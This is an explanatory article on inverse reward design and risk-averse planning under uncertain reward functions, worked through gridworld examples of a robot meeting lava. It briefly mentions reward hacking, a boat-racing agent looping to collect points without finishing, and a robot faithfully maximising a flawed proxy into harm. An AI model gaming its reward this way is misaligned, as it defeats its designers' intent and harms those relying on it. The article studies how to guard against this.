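# Risk-averse planning under an uncertain reward function: inverse reward design and robust imitation learning

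## What does it mean for a robot to be unsure of its reward function?

Risk-averse planning under an uncertain reward function is a way for a robot or other artificial agent to choose actions when its builders have given it incomplete or faulty evidence about its goal. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible goals and looks for behaviour that has acceptable results even under the unfavourable ones. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns or plans to maximise a numerical score called the reward. The method's founding papers appeared between 2017 and 2021.

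*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, that has to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, trains a perception system to tell them apart, and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Then Rob meets lava, which Alice never considered. The perception system classifies it meaninglessly, and the reward function turns that classification into an arbitrary reward. If that reward is not too low and the lava lies on the shortest route, Rob's planner correctly maximises the reward function Alice wrote by driving him into the lava.

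The proxy reward is the one Alice wrote. The true reward is the one she wanted, which would have included a heavy penalty for lava, and Rob never sees it. The two would have produced the same driving everywhere Alice tested the robot, because none of those places contained lava. Leaving out the penalty is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava, and a robot that took into account where she tested it could infer this.

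### States, policies and weights

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which grid cell Rob occupies. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving north. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, so they can account for a wheel that slips one time in twenty. A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and either a limit on how far ahead the agent looks or a discount that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Its value under a given reward function is the total reward it collects on average, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

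Most of the research described here uses a simple form of reward, a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng assumed this form for a driver's reward in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), where driving was their example of a task whose aims are hard to trade off by hand. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as whether a cell is dirt, grass or the target. The reward is each feature times its weight, added up. If dirt has weight −1 and grass −3, a route with six dirt cells and two grass cells scores −12. The route's feature counts are six dirt and two grass. For a policy whose outcome varies from run to run, the feature counts are averages. If w is the list of weights and μ(π) the feature counts of policy π, the value of the policy is w · μ(π).

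Rob can work out the feature counts from the map and the way it moves, but it cannot know the weights, which are in Alice's head.

### From one goal to many

A person can convey a goal to an agent by demonstrating the task instead of writing a reward function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward function behind the demonstrated behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is large, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good.

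Several non-trivial reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of a small MDP in which the expert keeps steering back to state A. The expert's usual action in A leads back to A with probability 0.4, and to states B and C with probability 0.3 each. The expert may like A, or may like B or C and return to A because that is the way to get there. The behaviour fits all three explanations. The ambiguity is greater if the observer does not know how the expert chooses actions to reach a goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results showing that many combinations of goal and planning style explain the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations does not in general identify the right one.

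Ramachandran and Amir's method assigns a probability to each possible reward function instead of looking for a single one. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before any evidence, and updates it on what the expert does, assuming that an expert is more likely to choose actions that earn more reward in the long run. The result is the posterior over rewards, the probability that each reward function is the true one given the evidence. That evidence can be demonstrations (as here), a person's preferences between demonstrations, or a proxy reward such as Alice's, interpreted in light of the setting she wrote it for. A computer cannot list every reward function, so in practice it samples perhaps a few hundred from the posterior. Each one drawn is a candidate reward.

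A robot is unsure of its reward function only in the sense that its program holds several candidate reward functions and a probability for each, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has just one.

### Ignorance and chance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary, while the result of the toss can't be known in advance. Rob's uncertainty about whether a wheel will slip is aleatoric, while uncertainty about what Alice thinks of lava is epistemic. The methods in this field address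 epistemic uncertainty about the goal.

A robot can also be unsure how the world works. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as unknown. It judges a policy by applying a risk measure, a formula that condenses a spread of outcomes into one cautious number, to the policy's return. Rob, by contrast, may have an exact model of how its wheels would carry it across the lava and still not know the reward for crossing.

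An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the distinction matters in practice, though the uncertainty was about a crash probability rather than the goal, which was fixed. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), an agent planned a drive from recorded data. A short route through three hazard cells did better on average than a long detour, but about 27 per cent of drives on it crashed. One planner estimated the crash probability from the record and applied a cautious rule that gives most weight to the worst outcomes. When the record held few observations of the hazard cells and no crashes, its estimate was zero, so the cautious rule had no effect and the planner took the short route. A second planner applied the same rule to the whole range of crash probabilities compatible with the record, and it never crashed, however much or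 little data it had.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small construction to show that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data removes. A hidden fair coin determines the label at location 1, while labels at location 0 are unrelated coin flips, and all the training data come from location 0. A million observations there reveal nothing about the hidden coin, which a single observation at location 1 would reveal completely. Young's example concerns prediction rather than robots, but Alice's testing ground has the same structure. However many drives over dirt and grass she approves, the agent's probabilities for the weight on lava remain those of its prior, whereas a single drive past a lava pit would tell it a great deal. Young also shows that when a small share of the training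 data does come from location 1, halving that share roughly doubles the number of observations the learner needs. Similarly, if few ordinary drives pass any lava, a designer would need a great many of them to learn its weight.

### Why planning for the average ignores the spread

Having a posterior does not by itself make an agent careful. The obvious thing to do with one is to choose the policy with the highest value on average over the candidates, and a line of algebra shows what comes of that:

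E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π)

The left side is the value of policy π averaged over the posterior, and the right side is its value under the single reward function whose weights are the posterior means. They are equal because the feature counts μ(π) depend on the policy and the world's dynamics, neither of which changes with the weights. So the policy that is best on average is also the best for the mean reward. Choosing a policy this way ignores how much the candidate reward functions disagree and how bad the worst of them is.

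A policy that is optimal for the mean reward also maximises expected value over the whole distribution of rewards, whether or not the reward is defined by features. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007 for any finite MDP, using the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the list of rewards at each state. They found the result convenient because it replaces an awkward optimisation over a whole distribution with one ordinary planning problem. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues saw it as a defect, writing that planning on the average would ["ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve"]. Javed, Brown and colleagues write in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) that methods that do infer a distribution over rewards usually optimise only its mean or its most probable member.

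Planning with the average reward is sometimes harmless. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a robot does not know how much its owner values paperclips relative to staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The owner can make two items and makes two staples, so the robot infers that θ is below one third, and its average estimate becomes one sixth. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixture is worth 50. Using the average does no harm here because 90 staples is the best choice for every value of θ that is still possible. In the lava example, the candidate reward functions disagree about which route is best, and the average hides this disagreement.

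The equivalence holds only if the robot acts alone and receives no further evidence about its reward, as the 2016 paper states. If the robot can ask its owner a question, the spread of candidate rewards matters even to an agent that cares only about average reward, because the answer is more valuable when the candidates favor different actions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a related point about uncertainty in general. They grant that its source may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide now, as Bayesians often argue, but say it matters when the agent can refuse, wait or find out more.

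### Two routes to the target

In a made-up example that later sections will reuse, each step on dirt has a reward of −1. The short route to the target has four dirt steps and one step on terrain that Rob has never met, while the long route has eight dirt steps. Rob's posterior consists of ten equally likely candidate reward functions. Nine of them treat the unfamiliar terrain as mildly pleasant ground and give the step a reward of +1, and the other gives it −20.

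| Route | Dirt steps | Unseen steps | Value under each of the nine | Value under the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | −3 | −24 | −5.1 |
| Long | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The mean value of the unseen step is (9 × 1 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the short route again scores −4 − 1.1 = −5.1. A risk-neutral planner, which considers only averages, takes the short route. It would make the same choice if all ten candidates valued the step at −1.1, leaving no uncertainty. It would avoid the short route only if the tenth candidate valued the step below −49, or if the probability of −20 rose from 10 to about 24 per cent. A planner that kept only the step's most probable value, +1, would score the short route higher still, at −3.

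On these numbers, a Bayesian would say the risk-neutral planner is right, because −5.1 is better than −8, but this ignores the difference between ignorance and chance. Suppose Rob makes the trip a hundred times. If the terrain were known to be firm ground that gives way on one crossing in ten, about ten crossings would go badly. But Rob's 10 per cent is a doubt about what Alice wants, which is the same on every trip, so either all hundred crossings are fine or all are disasters. The expected reward is the same whether the 10 per cent reflects chance or ignorance, but an owner with one robot and one lawn may reasonably feel differently about the two.

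How much this uncertainty should matter depends on what can go wrong. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) compare a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. They think the car should slow down or change lanes but that the vacuum has much less need for caution.

Two alternatives to the average are common in the literature. Worst-case planning, also called maximin, picks the behaviour whose lowest value over the candidates is highest. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, scores a behaviour by its average value over only the worst few per cent of candidates. The user chooses the percentage. Both methods depend on how the candidates differ, so the tenth candidate can change Rob's route under either one.

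## How can a written reward function be read as evidence of what its designer wanted?

The two-route example assumed Rob's ten candidate rewards. Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, derives such candidates from the reward function Alice wrote. Rob treats her function as evidence of what she wants and works out which true rewards would have made her likely to write it.

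Inverse reinforcement learning treats demonstrations as evidence of what a person wants. In IRD the evidence is a written reward function, so Rob needs a model of how people write them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way people understand one another's remarks. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Rob's conclusions likewise depend on the reward functions Alice could have written but didn't.

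### The designer's problem and its inverse

Alice's task is a reward design problem, which has four parts: the true reward, a world model (an MDP without its reward) that represents the setting she expects, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how an agent behaves in that setting when it plans with each proxy. She succeeds if the proxy she picks produces behaviour that scores highly on the true reward. The formulation goes back to work by Singh and others in 2010, which studied a different reason for the gap between the proxy and the true reward. An agent with limited abilities may score higher on the true reward if its designer gives it some other reward to pursue. In IRD, the limited party is Alice, and the proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

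Some newer versions of the problem leave out the true reward function. *RDA* (2026), which concerns a system that produces reward functions automatically, defines the best reward function as the one whose trained policy scores highest for matching a text or video instruction.

IRD inverts Alice's design problem. Rob knows the world model, the set of possible proxies, the model of the agent's behaviour and the proxy that Alice chose, and he infers a posterior over the true reward. His one assumption about Alice is that she is more likely to choose a proxy the more true reward it leads the agent to earn in the training setting.

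The restriction to the training setting is essential because if Rob assumed that Alice's proxy produced good behaviour everywhere, he would have to conclude that she approves of driving over lava. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a comparable condition in its model of proxy rewards. The true reward is random and unknown to the agent, and given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment where the agent is deployed. In Alice's case, this means that the presence of lava at deployment did not influence what she wrote.

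### Reading a penalty on grass

Let w̃ be the weights of Alice's proxy, w a candidate for the true weights, and μ(w̃) the feature counts that Rob collects on the training map when he plans with w̃. The assumption then becomes a formula:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · μ(w̃))

If w is the true reward, w · μ(w̃) is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy w̃ produces in training. The number β represents how competent Rob thinks Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any proxy, so her choice carries no information about what she wants. When β is very large, she almost certainly writes a proxy that produces the best behaviour available.

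Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = the sum of exp(β w · μ(w′)) over every proxy w′ that Alice could have written

If the weights vary continuously, the sum is an integral. Z(w) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities of all possible proxies add up to one for a given true reward. Its value differs from one candidate w to the next, so Rob can't leave it out.

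To see what the formula does, suppose the training map has a short route to the target with four dirt cells and two grass cells, and a long route with eight dirt cells. Rob already knows that a dirt cell is worth −1, and Alice writes −3 for grass. Rob always takes the route with the higher score, so under this proxy he takes the long route, which scores −8, over the short one, which scores −10. To keep the sum short, suppose Alice could have written only one other proxy, with grass at −1, which would have sent him along the short route. With β = 1 and four equally probable candidates for the true weight on grass, the formula gives the following results.

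| True weight on grass | True value of long route | True value of short route | Probability that Alice writes −3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| −1 | −8 | −6 | 0.12 | 5.9% |
| −3 | −8 | −10 | 0.88 | 43.6% |
| −30 | −8 | −64 | 1.00 | 49.6% |

Rob infers from Alice's −3 only that the penalty for a grass cell is probably at least 2, the level above which the detour is worthwhile. He even considers a weight of −30 slightly more probable than −3, because the short route would have been a worse mistake under −30.

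In the table, the long route is worth −8 under every candidate, so the numerator exp(β w · μ(w̃)) is the same in all four rows. The posterior differs between rows only because of the constant Z(w), which depends on how good the alternative would have been.

Leaving out the normalizing constant can produce worse errors than learning nothing. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, study a robot arm that learns from a demonstration whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. In their example, a horizontal cup scores −5 if the person wants it horizontal, the best possible score under that goal. If the person wants it vertical, a horizontal cup scores about −1.6, the worst possible score under that goal. A robot that ignores the constant compares −1.6 with −5 and decides that a person who has just held the cup horizontally wants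 it vertical. Hoegerman and Losey prove that, with a linear reward and weights of unit length, a robot can safely ignore the constant only if the feature counts of all possible behaviours lie on a sphere centred at zero, which is rarely true in real tasks.

The result also depends on which proxies Alice could have written. If she had ten to choose from, nine of which sent Rob the long way, her choice would be weaker evidence. In the table, a true weight of −3 is about 7.4 times as probable as −1, but with the longer list the ratio falls to about 1.8 because most of its proxies would have produced the detour anyway.

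### Two ways to approximate the constant

With two proxies, the constant is a sum of two terms. In general, each term requires solving a separate planning problem, because μ(w′) is the result of planning on the training map with the weights w′. With ten possible settings per weight, four weights would require solving 10,000 planning problems, and the 50 features that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in their harder tests would require solving 10⁵⁰.

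The posterior also has a second constant, which makes it sum to one over all the candidates. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confused the two constants and wrongly thought the integral over proxies should have been over true rewards. Standard sampling methods compare candidates in pairs, so the second constant cancels. Z(w) remains because it differs between the two candidates. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable.

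The sampling approximation replaces the full set of proxies with N of them drawn at random:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · μ_w) + Σ exp(β w · μ_i)

Here μ_i denotes the feature counts that the i-th sampled proxy produces on the training map. The program needs to compute these only once, because they do not depend on the candidate w. The extra first term uses μ_w, the feature counts that Rob would collect if he planned with w, so the program must solve one more planning problem for each new candidate.

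The formula above follows the revised text, which has both the exponential and β in the first term and is surely what was meant. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings omits β, and another copy omits both. Without the exponential, the first term for a grass weight of −1 in the example would be −6, which would make the whole "constant" negative and so give a negative probability. Omitting β makes no difference if β = 1, but otherwise it puts the candidate's own behaviour on a different scale from the rest.

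Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that the extra term helped in practice, but the grass map illustrates why it would. Suppose the program draws three proxies and all of them send Rob the long way. Without the extra term, Alice's choice is equally probable under true weights of −1 and −3, because the sample doesn't include the short route, which a designer who hardly minded grass could have had. The extra term adds the best behaviour under each candidate weight, and the probabilities become about 0.10 for −1 and 0.25 for −3. Hoegerman and Losey prove a related result for demonstrations. As the assumed competence of the teacher grows, the constant is made up almost entirely of the term for the best behaviour, which a finite random sample may miss. They propose a different sampling method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, which inferred people's rewards more accurately than the approximations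 they compared it with, in simulations and user studies.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes. It borrows from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2008 in which a demonstrator takes each possible route ξ with probability proportional to exp(w · φ(ξ)), where φ(ξ) is the feature counts of that route. If Rob saw n such demonstrations with average feature counts μ, their joint probability would be

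exp(n w · μ) / (Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)))ⁿ

with the sum running over all routes. Putting β for n and μ(w̃) for μ gives exactly the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. So Rob plans on the training map with Alice's proxy, notes the feature counts, pretends that she has shown him β demonstrations with those counts, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The better he believes Alice to be at writing rewards, the more demonstrations he pretends to have seen.

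This usually takes much less computation, but it solves a slightly different problem. With the list of ten proxies on the grass map, it would again favour −3 over −1 by 7.4 to 1, because the map has two routes however many proxies lead to each. It also counts routes that no sensible proxy would produce, such as pointless loops.

Both the exact posterior and the demonstration version use Alice's proxy only through the behaviour it produces in training, so two proxies that produce the same training behaviour give Rob the same posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this. Oddly, though, if Alice wrote a penalty of −1,000 for lava but specified a training map without any, Rob would be exactly as unsure about lava as if she had never mentioned it. For the penalty to count, she would have to put lava somewhere in the world model.

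### Shifting the features

Alice's choice of zero point for a feature is arbitrary, so it should not affect the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it affects neither the exact posterior nor the demonstration version. Suppose every route on the training map now starts by crossing two more grass cells. Every route's feature counts shift by the same amount, φ₀, so the best route under each proxy stays the best, and Rob's behaviour changes only by the two extra cells. The numerator and every term of Z(w) gain the same factor, exp(β w · φ₀), which cancels.

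As a result, Rob learns nothing about the weight of a feature that is the same on every route. If all the routes on the training map end at the target, the weight Alice put on the target has no effect on the posterior, though she may think it the most important number in her reward function. To learn that reaching the target matters, Rob needs a training setting in which he could fail to reach it.

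### Why lava keeps its prior

Suppose now that Rob has a feature for lava. Its count on a route is the number of lava cells he crosses. The training map contains no lava, so this count is zero for Rob's behaviour under every proxy Alice could have written, including the one she chose.

Split the candidate weights into w_known, for dirt, grass and target, and w_lava. In the numerator, the lava weight contributes β × w_lava × 0. It contributes the same to each term of Z(w). The fraction exp(β w · μ(w̃)) / Z(w) therefore depends only on w_known, and

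P(w_known, w_lava | w̃) ∝ P(w_known, w_lava) × (a factor without w_lava)

If the prior treats the two sets of weights as independent, the posterior on the lava weight is the same as the prior. This also holds under either approximation, because neither the sampled proxies nor the list of routes can contain any lava. If the prior links the two sets, for instance by making people who dislike grass more likely to dislike lava, then what Rob learns about grass will also shift his estimate for lava. That shift comes only from the link in the prior, since his distribution over the lava weight given any particular grass weight does not change.

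IRD's contribution here is thus to leave Rob as uncertain about the weight of lava as he was at the start, while narrowing his range of possible weights for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as getting the right kind of uncertainty, which depends on the environment Alice designed the reward for.

But the spread comes from the prior, which the programmer chooses. In the two-route example, Rob's nine-to-one odds that the unfamiliar terrain was pleasant would be the odds he started with. If the programmer had chosen a prior in which every terrain is worth between 0 and +1, no candidate reward function would penalise lava, and no planner, however cautious, would avoid it because of a penalty. A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked what to do about the prior, without expecting a universal answer. The published paper says only that IRD cannot work well unless the prior gives some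 weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

The argument so far also assumes that Rob has a lava detector, even though Alice never thought to build one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and half of their tests, described in the next section, leave the detector out.

### Two sensors that stop agreeing

Lava is an example of a negative side effect, where the designer leaves something out of the reward. IRD can also represent reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In a boat-racing game, for example, scoring points and winning may go together on the tracks the designer considers when writing the reward, but another track may have a loop where the boat can collect points forever without finishing.

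The gridworld version has two sensors, each of which reports whether a cell is grass, dirt or target, so there are six features. On the training map the sensors always agree. On the test map they disagree about lava, which looks like grass to sensor 1 and like the target to sensor 2. A reward function that relies on sensor 2 would send Rob straight into it. (The text of the paper implies that the proxy relies on sensor 2, while a figure caption names sensor 1, but the trap would not work with sensor 1.)

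Because the sensors agree in training, each route has the same grass count from both of them, and the same holds for dirt and target. If m is the number of grass cells on a route, the two grass weights a₁ and a₂ contribute a₁m + a₂m = (a₁ + a₂)m. Only their sum affects the value of any training behaviour, so Alice's proxy tells Rob something about the sum and nothing about how she would divide it between the sensors. In a made-up case where a target cell is worth +10 in total and a grass cell −3, all of these candidates fit her proxy equally well:

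| Weights | Value of a real target cell | Value of a lava cell |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on sensor 1 | 10 | −3 |
| Everything on sensor 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Half on each | 10 | 3.5 |
| Target +30 on sensor 1 and −20 on sensor 2, grass on sensor 1 only | 10 | −23 |

All four rows match on the real target but differ widely on lava. The prior determines how probable the last row is, and a programmer who thought it absurd to give a sensor's "target" reading a negative weight could rule that row out. The lowest possible reward for lava would then be the same as the reward for grass.

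Lava and the sensors are mathematically the same case. Two candidate reward functions keep their prior odds relative to each other if the values they give each training behaviour are equal or always differ by the same constant. In a linear model, the weights of two such candidates differ only in directions that have no effect on training.

### Later work

Collecting proxies from more than one environment can shrink the set of free directions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treats each one as an observation of the same true reward. If Alice writes one proxy for a lawn and another for a volcano, the lava weight no longer drops out, but she has to anticipate that the robot might encounter a volcano. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the 2017 assumption with a designer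 who selects from a known set of options. If that set is small, the normalizing constant can become a finite sum.

More recent work has mostly scaled up the related problem of inferring rewards from demonstrations and preferences. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the training of a language model on human feedback as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. They use a variational approximation, which fits a convenient distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, as earlier methods did, and they report better results than existing alignment methods. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian inference to the objectives that language models have implicitly acquired. They argue that earlier methods either produce a single overconfident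 estimate or fail to deal with the ambiguity in inferring a reward.

Linear features are the other obstacle to scale. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) drops them. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search keeps those that best explain an expert's behaviour. People can read the resulting code, which led to strong policies on simulated robots and phone-control tasks. But the method outputs a reward function with no probabilities attached, so a cautious planner has no range of possible rewards to plan against.

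Language models can also supply evidence that training lacks. *Masked IRL* uses one to work out from an instruction which parts of the state matter, and makes the learned reward insensitive to the others. In the two-sensor world, an instruction to go by sensor 1 would settle which sensor matters, which training data cannot do if the sensors always agree. *GIFT* (2026) addresses new states more directly. A language model infers the person's intent and then matches each new state to a training state that is equivalent given that intent, if there is one. The reward function, which is linear in the features, then scores the matched state instead of the unfamiliar one. If the language model matched lava with an obstacle Alice had steered around, Rob would avoid it without needing to be cautious. If it matched lava with dirt, Rob would cross, and the disagreement between candidate reward functions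 that might have stopped him would be gone. IRD keeps Rob's uncertainty explicit, while a method like *GIFT* replaces it with a guess, probably a good one in the case of lava, since language models are trained on text about volcanoes.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a different kind of uncertainty. A language model writes the reward function, and the method measures uncertainty over the components of the code to decide which to refine. This uncertainty could be low even if every version of the code omits lava.

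*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes an argument similar to the lava one, about programs that draw several answers from a language model and keep the one that a learned reward scores highest. In its linear model, the learned reward can be wrong only in directions that the true reward does not depend on, which represent answers unlike the training data. Any score the learned reward gives in those directions is therefore spurious and can be ignored. Alice's true reward, however, has a large negative weight on lava, so a robot that ignored its score for lava would still drive through it.

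## How does planning for the worst plausible reward work, and did it avoid hidden hazards in gridworlds?

IRD leaves Rob with candidate rewards that assign similar values to grass but widely different values to lava. To make Rob cautious where the candidates differ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case over candidates sampled from the posterior. An appendix to their paper gives two versions, one using the lowest value of the whole route and the other using the lowest value of each step.

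### The worst total

The whole-route rule is:

choose the route ξ with the highest value of minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the sampled candidates, and φ(ξ) gives the feature counts of route ξ. In the two-route example, the short route is worth −3 under nine candidates and −24 under the tenth, so it scores −24. The long route is worth −8 under all ten. Rob therefore takes the long route, which the risk-neutral planner rejected.

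The rule is also far more sensitive to a single bad candidate. It rejects the short route if the tenth candidate values the unfamiliar step below −4, whereas the risk-neutral planner's threshold was −49. The tenth candidate's probability doesn't matter once it is in the sample, so one candidate in a thousand could keep Rob off the terrain.

A candidate's probability affects whether it gets into the sample. If a tenth of the posterior puts the step at −20, a sample of ten candidates misses it about 35 per cent of the time, and a sample of a hundred almost never does. The number of samples therefore implicitly sets how cautious the planner is. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis that reworks the IRD paper, makes this connection. The lowest of a set of samples tends to fall near a low percentile of the distribution, so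 the planner is roughly optimising value at risk (VaR), the value at the edge of the worst few per cent of outcomes. With ten samples, that edge is on average at about the 9th percentile, and with a hundred at about the 1st.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objected that a rational agent is supposed to maximise expected value. Hadfield-Menell answered that an agent planning for the average treats anything the designer overlooked as worth its prior mean. For all Rob knows, the red terrain could carry him straight to the target. The experiments used a Gaussian prior, which makes a wonderful terrain as likely as a terrible one. Hadfield-Menell attributed this choice to laziness and said that a better prior would have a heavy tail of failures. He agreed with Filan that the tail should be heavy only on the bad side. On this account, risk aversion lets a programmer build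 in the expectation that oversights can be catastrophic without working out the exact shape of the tail.

That defence holds only where oversights are likely to be costly, and so much better for a self-driving car than for a robot vacuum.

### The worst of every step

The per-step rule takes the minimum separately for each state sₜ along the route and adds up the results:

choose the route ξ with the highest value of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

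Suppose Rob has two candidates that disagree about two unfamiliar terrains, A and B.

| | Terrain A | Terrain B | Route over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Candidate 2 | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Lowest value | −5 | −5 | −4 |

Under the whole-route rule, a route that crosses one cell of each scores −4. Under the per-step rule it scores −5 − 5 = −10, which is lower than its value under either candidate. The planner in effect combines the worst parts of both candidates into a reward function that matches neither.

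The per-step score is never higher than the whole-route score. The candidate that is worst for the whole route gives each step at least that step's minimum reward, so its total is at least the sum of the minimums. The two scores are equal if one candidate is the worst at every step. This happens in the two-route example, where all ten candidates give dirt a reward of −1 and differ on only one step, so the short route scores −24 either way.

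The per-step rule is much easier to compute because the program can work out the lowest reward for each cell in advance and then use an ordinary planner. If each feature indicates a terrain type, the posterior reduces to one number per terrain, such as −1 for dirt and −20 for the unfamiliar one. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) aims to simplify planning in a similar way for a robot that learns from demonstrations. Its method estimates how uncertain each terrain's weight is and, at the end of training, produces a cautious reward function that steers the robot away from terrain with an uncertain weight. The robot then plans with one reward function while driving instead of many.

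The whole-route rule does not fit an MDP, because the effect of a step on the score depends on the steps before it. In the example above, if Rob has already crossed terrain A, he is at −5 under candidate 1 and +1 under candidate 2. Crossing B then brings both totals to −4, so his worst case improves by 1. If he has not crossed A, crossing B lowers his worst case from 0 to −5. An ordinary planner cannot represent this because it gives each cell a fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point instead to linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to limits. The program finds achievable feature counts μ that allow the largest number z satisfying z ≤ wᵢ · μ for every candidate.

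Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* that the IRD planner may be too pessimistic. They apply the minimum to a policy's average result over all its runs. If Rob has to cross either A or B, each choice has a worst value of −5. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives an average of −2 under both candidates, so the worst value is −2. Their planner can return mixed policies like this.

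Planning for the worst plausible reward also works without a posterior. The agent watches an expert and keeps every set of reward weights under which the expert's behaviour comes within a margin ε of the best possible. In one example, the expert takes a top route worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. With a margin of 25, the agent keeps both reward functions, because the expert falls at most 20 short of the best. The worst-case planner then takes the bottom route, which is worth 90 under either function, whereas an imitator that has to match the expert under every reward function stays on the top route.

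Huang and colleagues prove that a program can find the exact policy that does best under the worst plausible reward in polynomial time if it has a fast solver for ordinary MDPs. That method is slow in practice, so they also give an iterative one whose shortfall after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In their gridworld test, the expert demonstrated on a 10×10 map, and the agent then crossed a 50×50 map and avoided terrain that was absent from the demonstration. Their set-up more or less guarantees this. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and the demonstration provides no information about the new terrain's weight, so the planner can assume it is −1.

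### Where to put zero

Shifting the zero point of one candidate reward function can change a worst-case planner's choice, but not the choice of a planner that averages over the candidates. Suppose Rob has to choose between two actions and has two candidate reward functions.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 1, minus the value of action 2 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
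| Action 2, minus the value of action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original numbers, he picks action 1, whose worst value is 2. If the program first subtracts the value of action 2 under each candidate, he picks action 2. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between the actions under either candidate. Action 1 is still ahead by 4 under candidate 1 and behind by 1 under candidate 2, so its average lead is still 1.5.

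After the subtraction, action 2 is worth zero under every candidate reward, so Rob picks another action only if it is worth more than zero under all of them. The action whose value is subtracted becomes the default, so Rob would have picked action 1 if the program had subtracted that action's value instead.

IRD cannot determine what constant to add to a reward function, because candidates that differ only by a constant on every training route fit Alice's proxy equally well. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took a long time to find out why. The sampling program lets the constant drift at random, so the lowest value in the sample depends more on which candidate has the lowest constant than on the rewards themselves.

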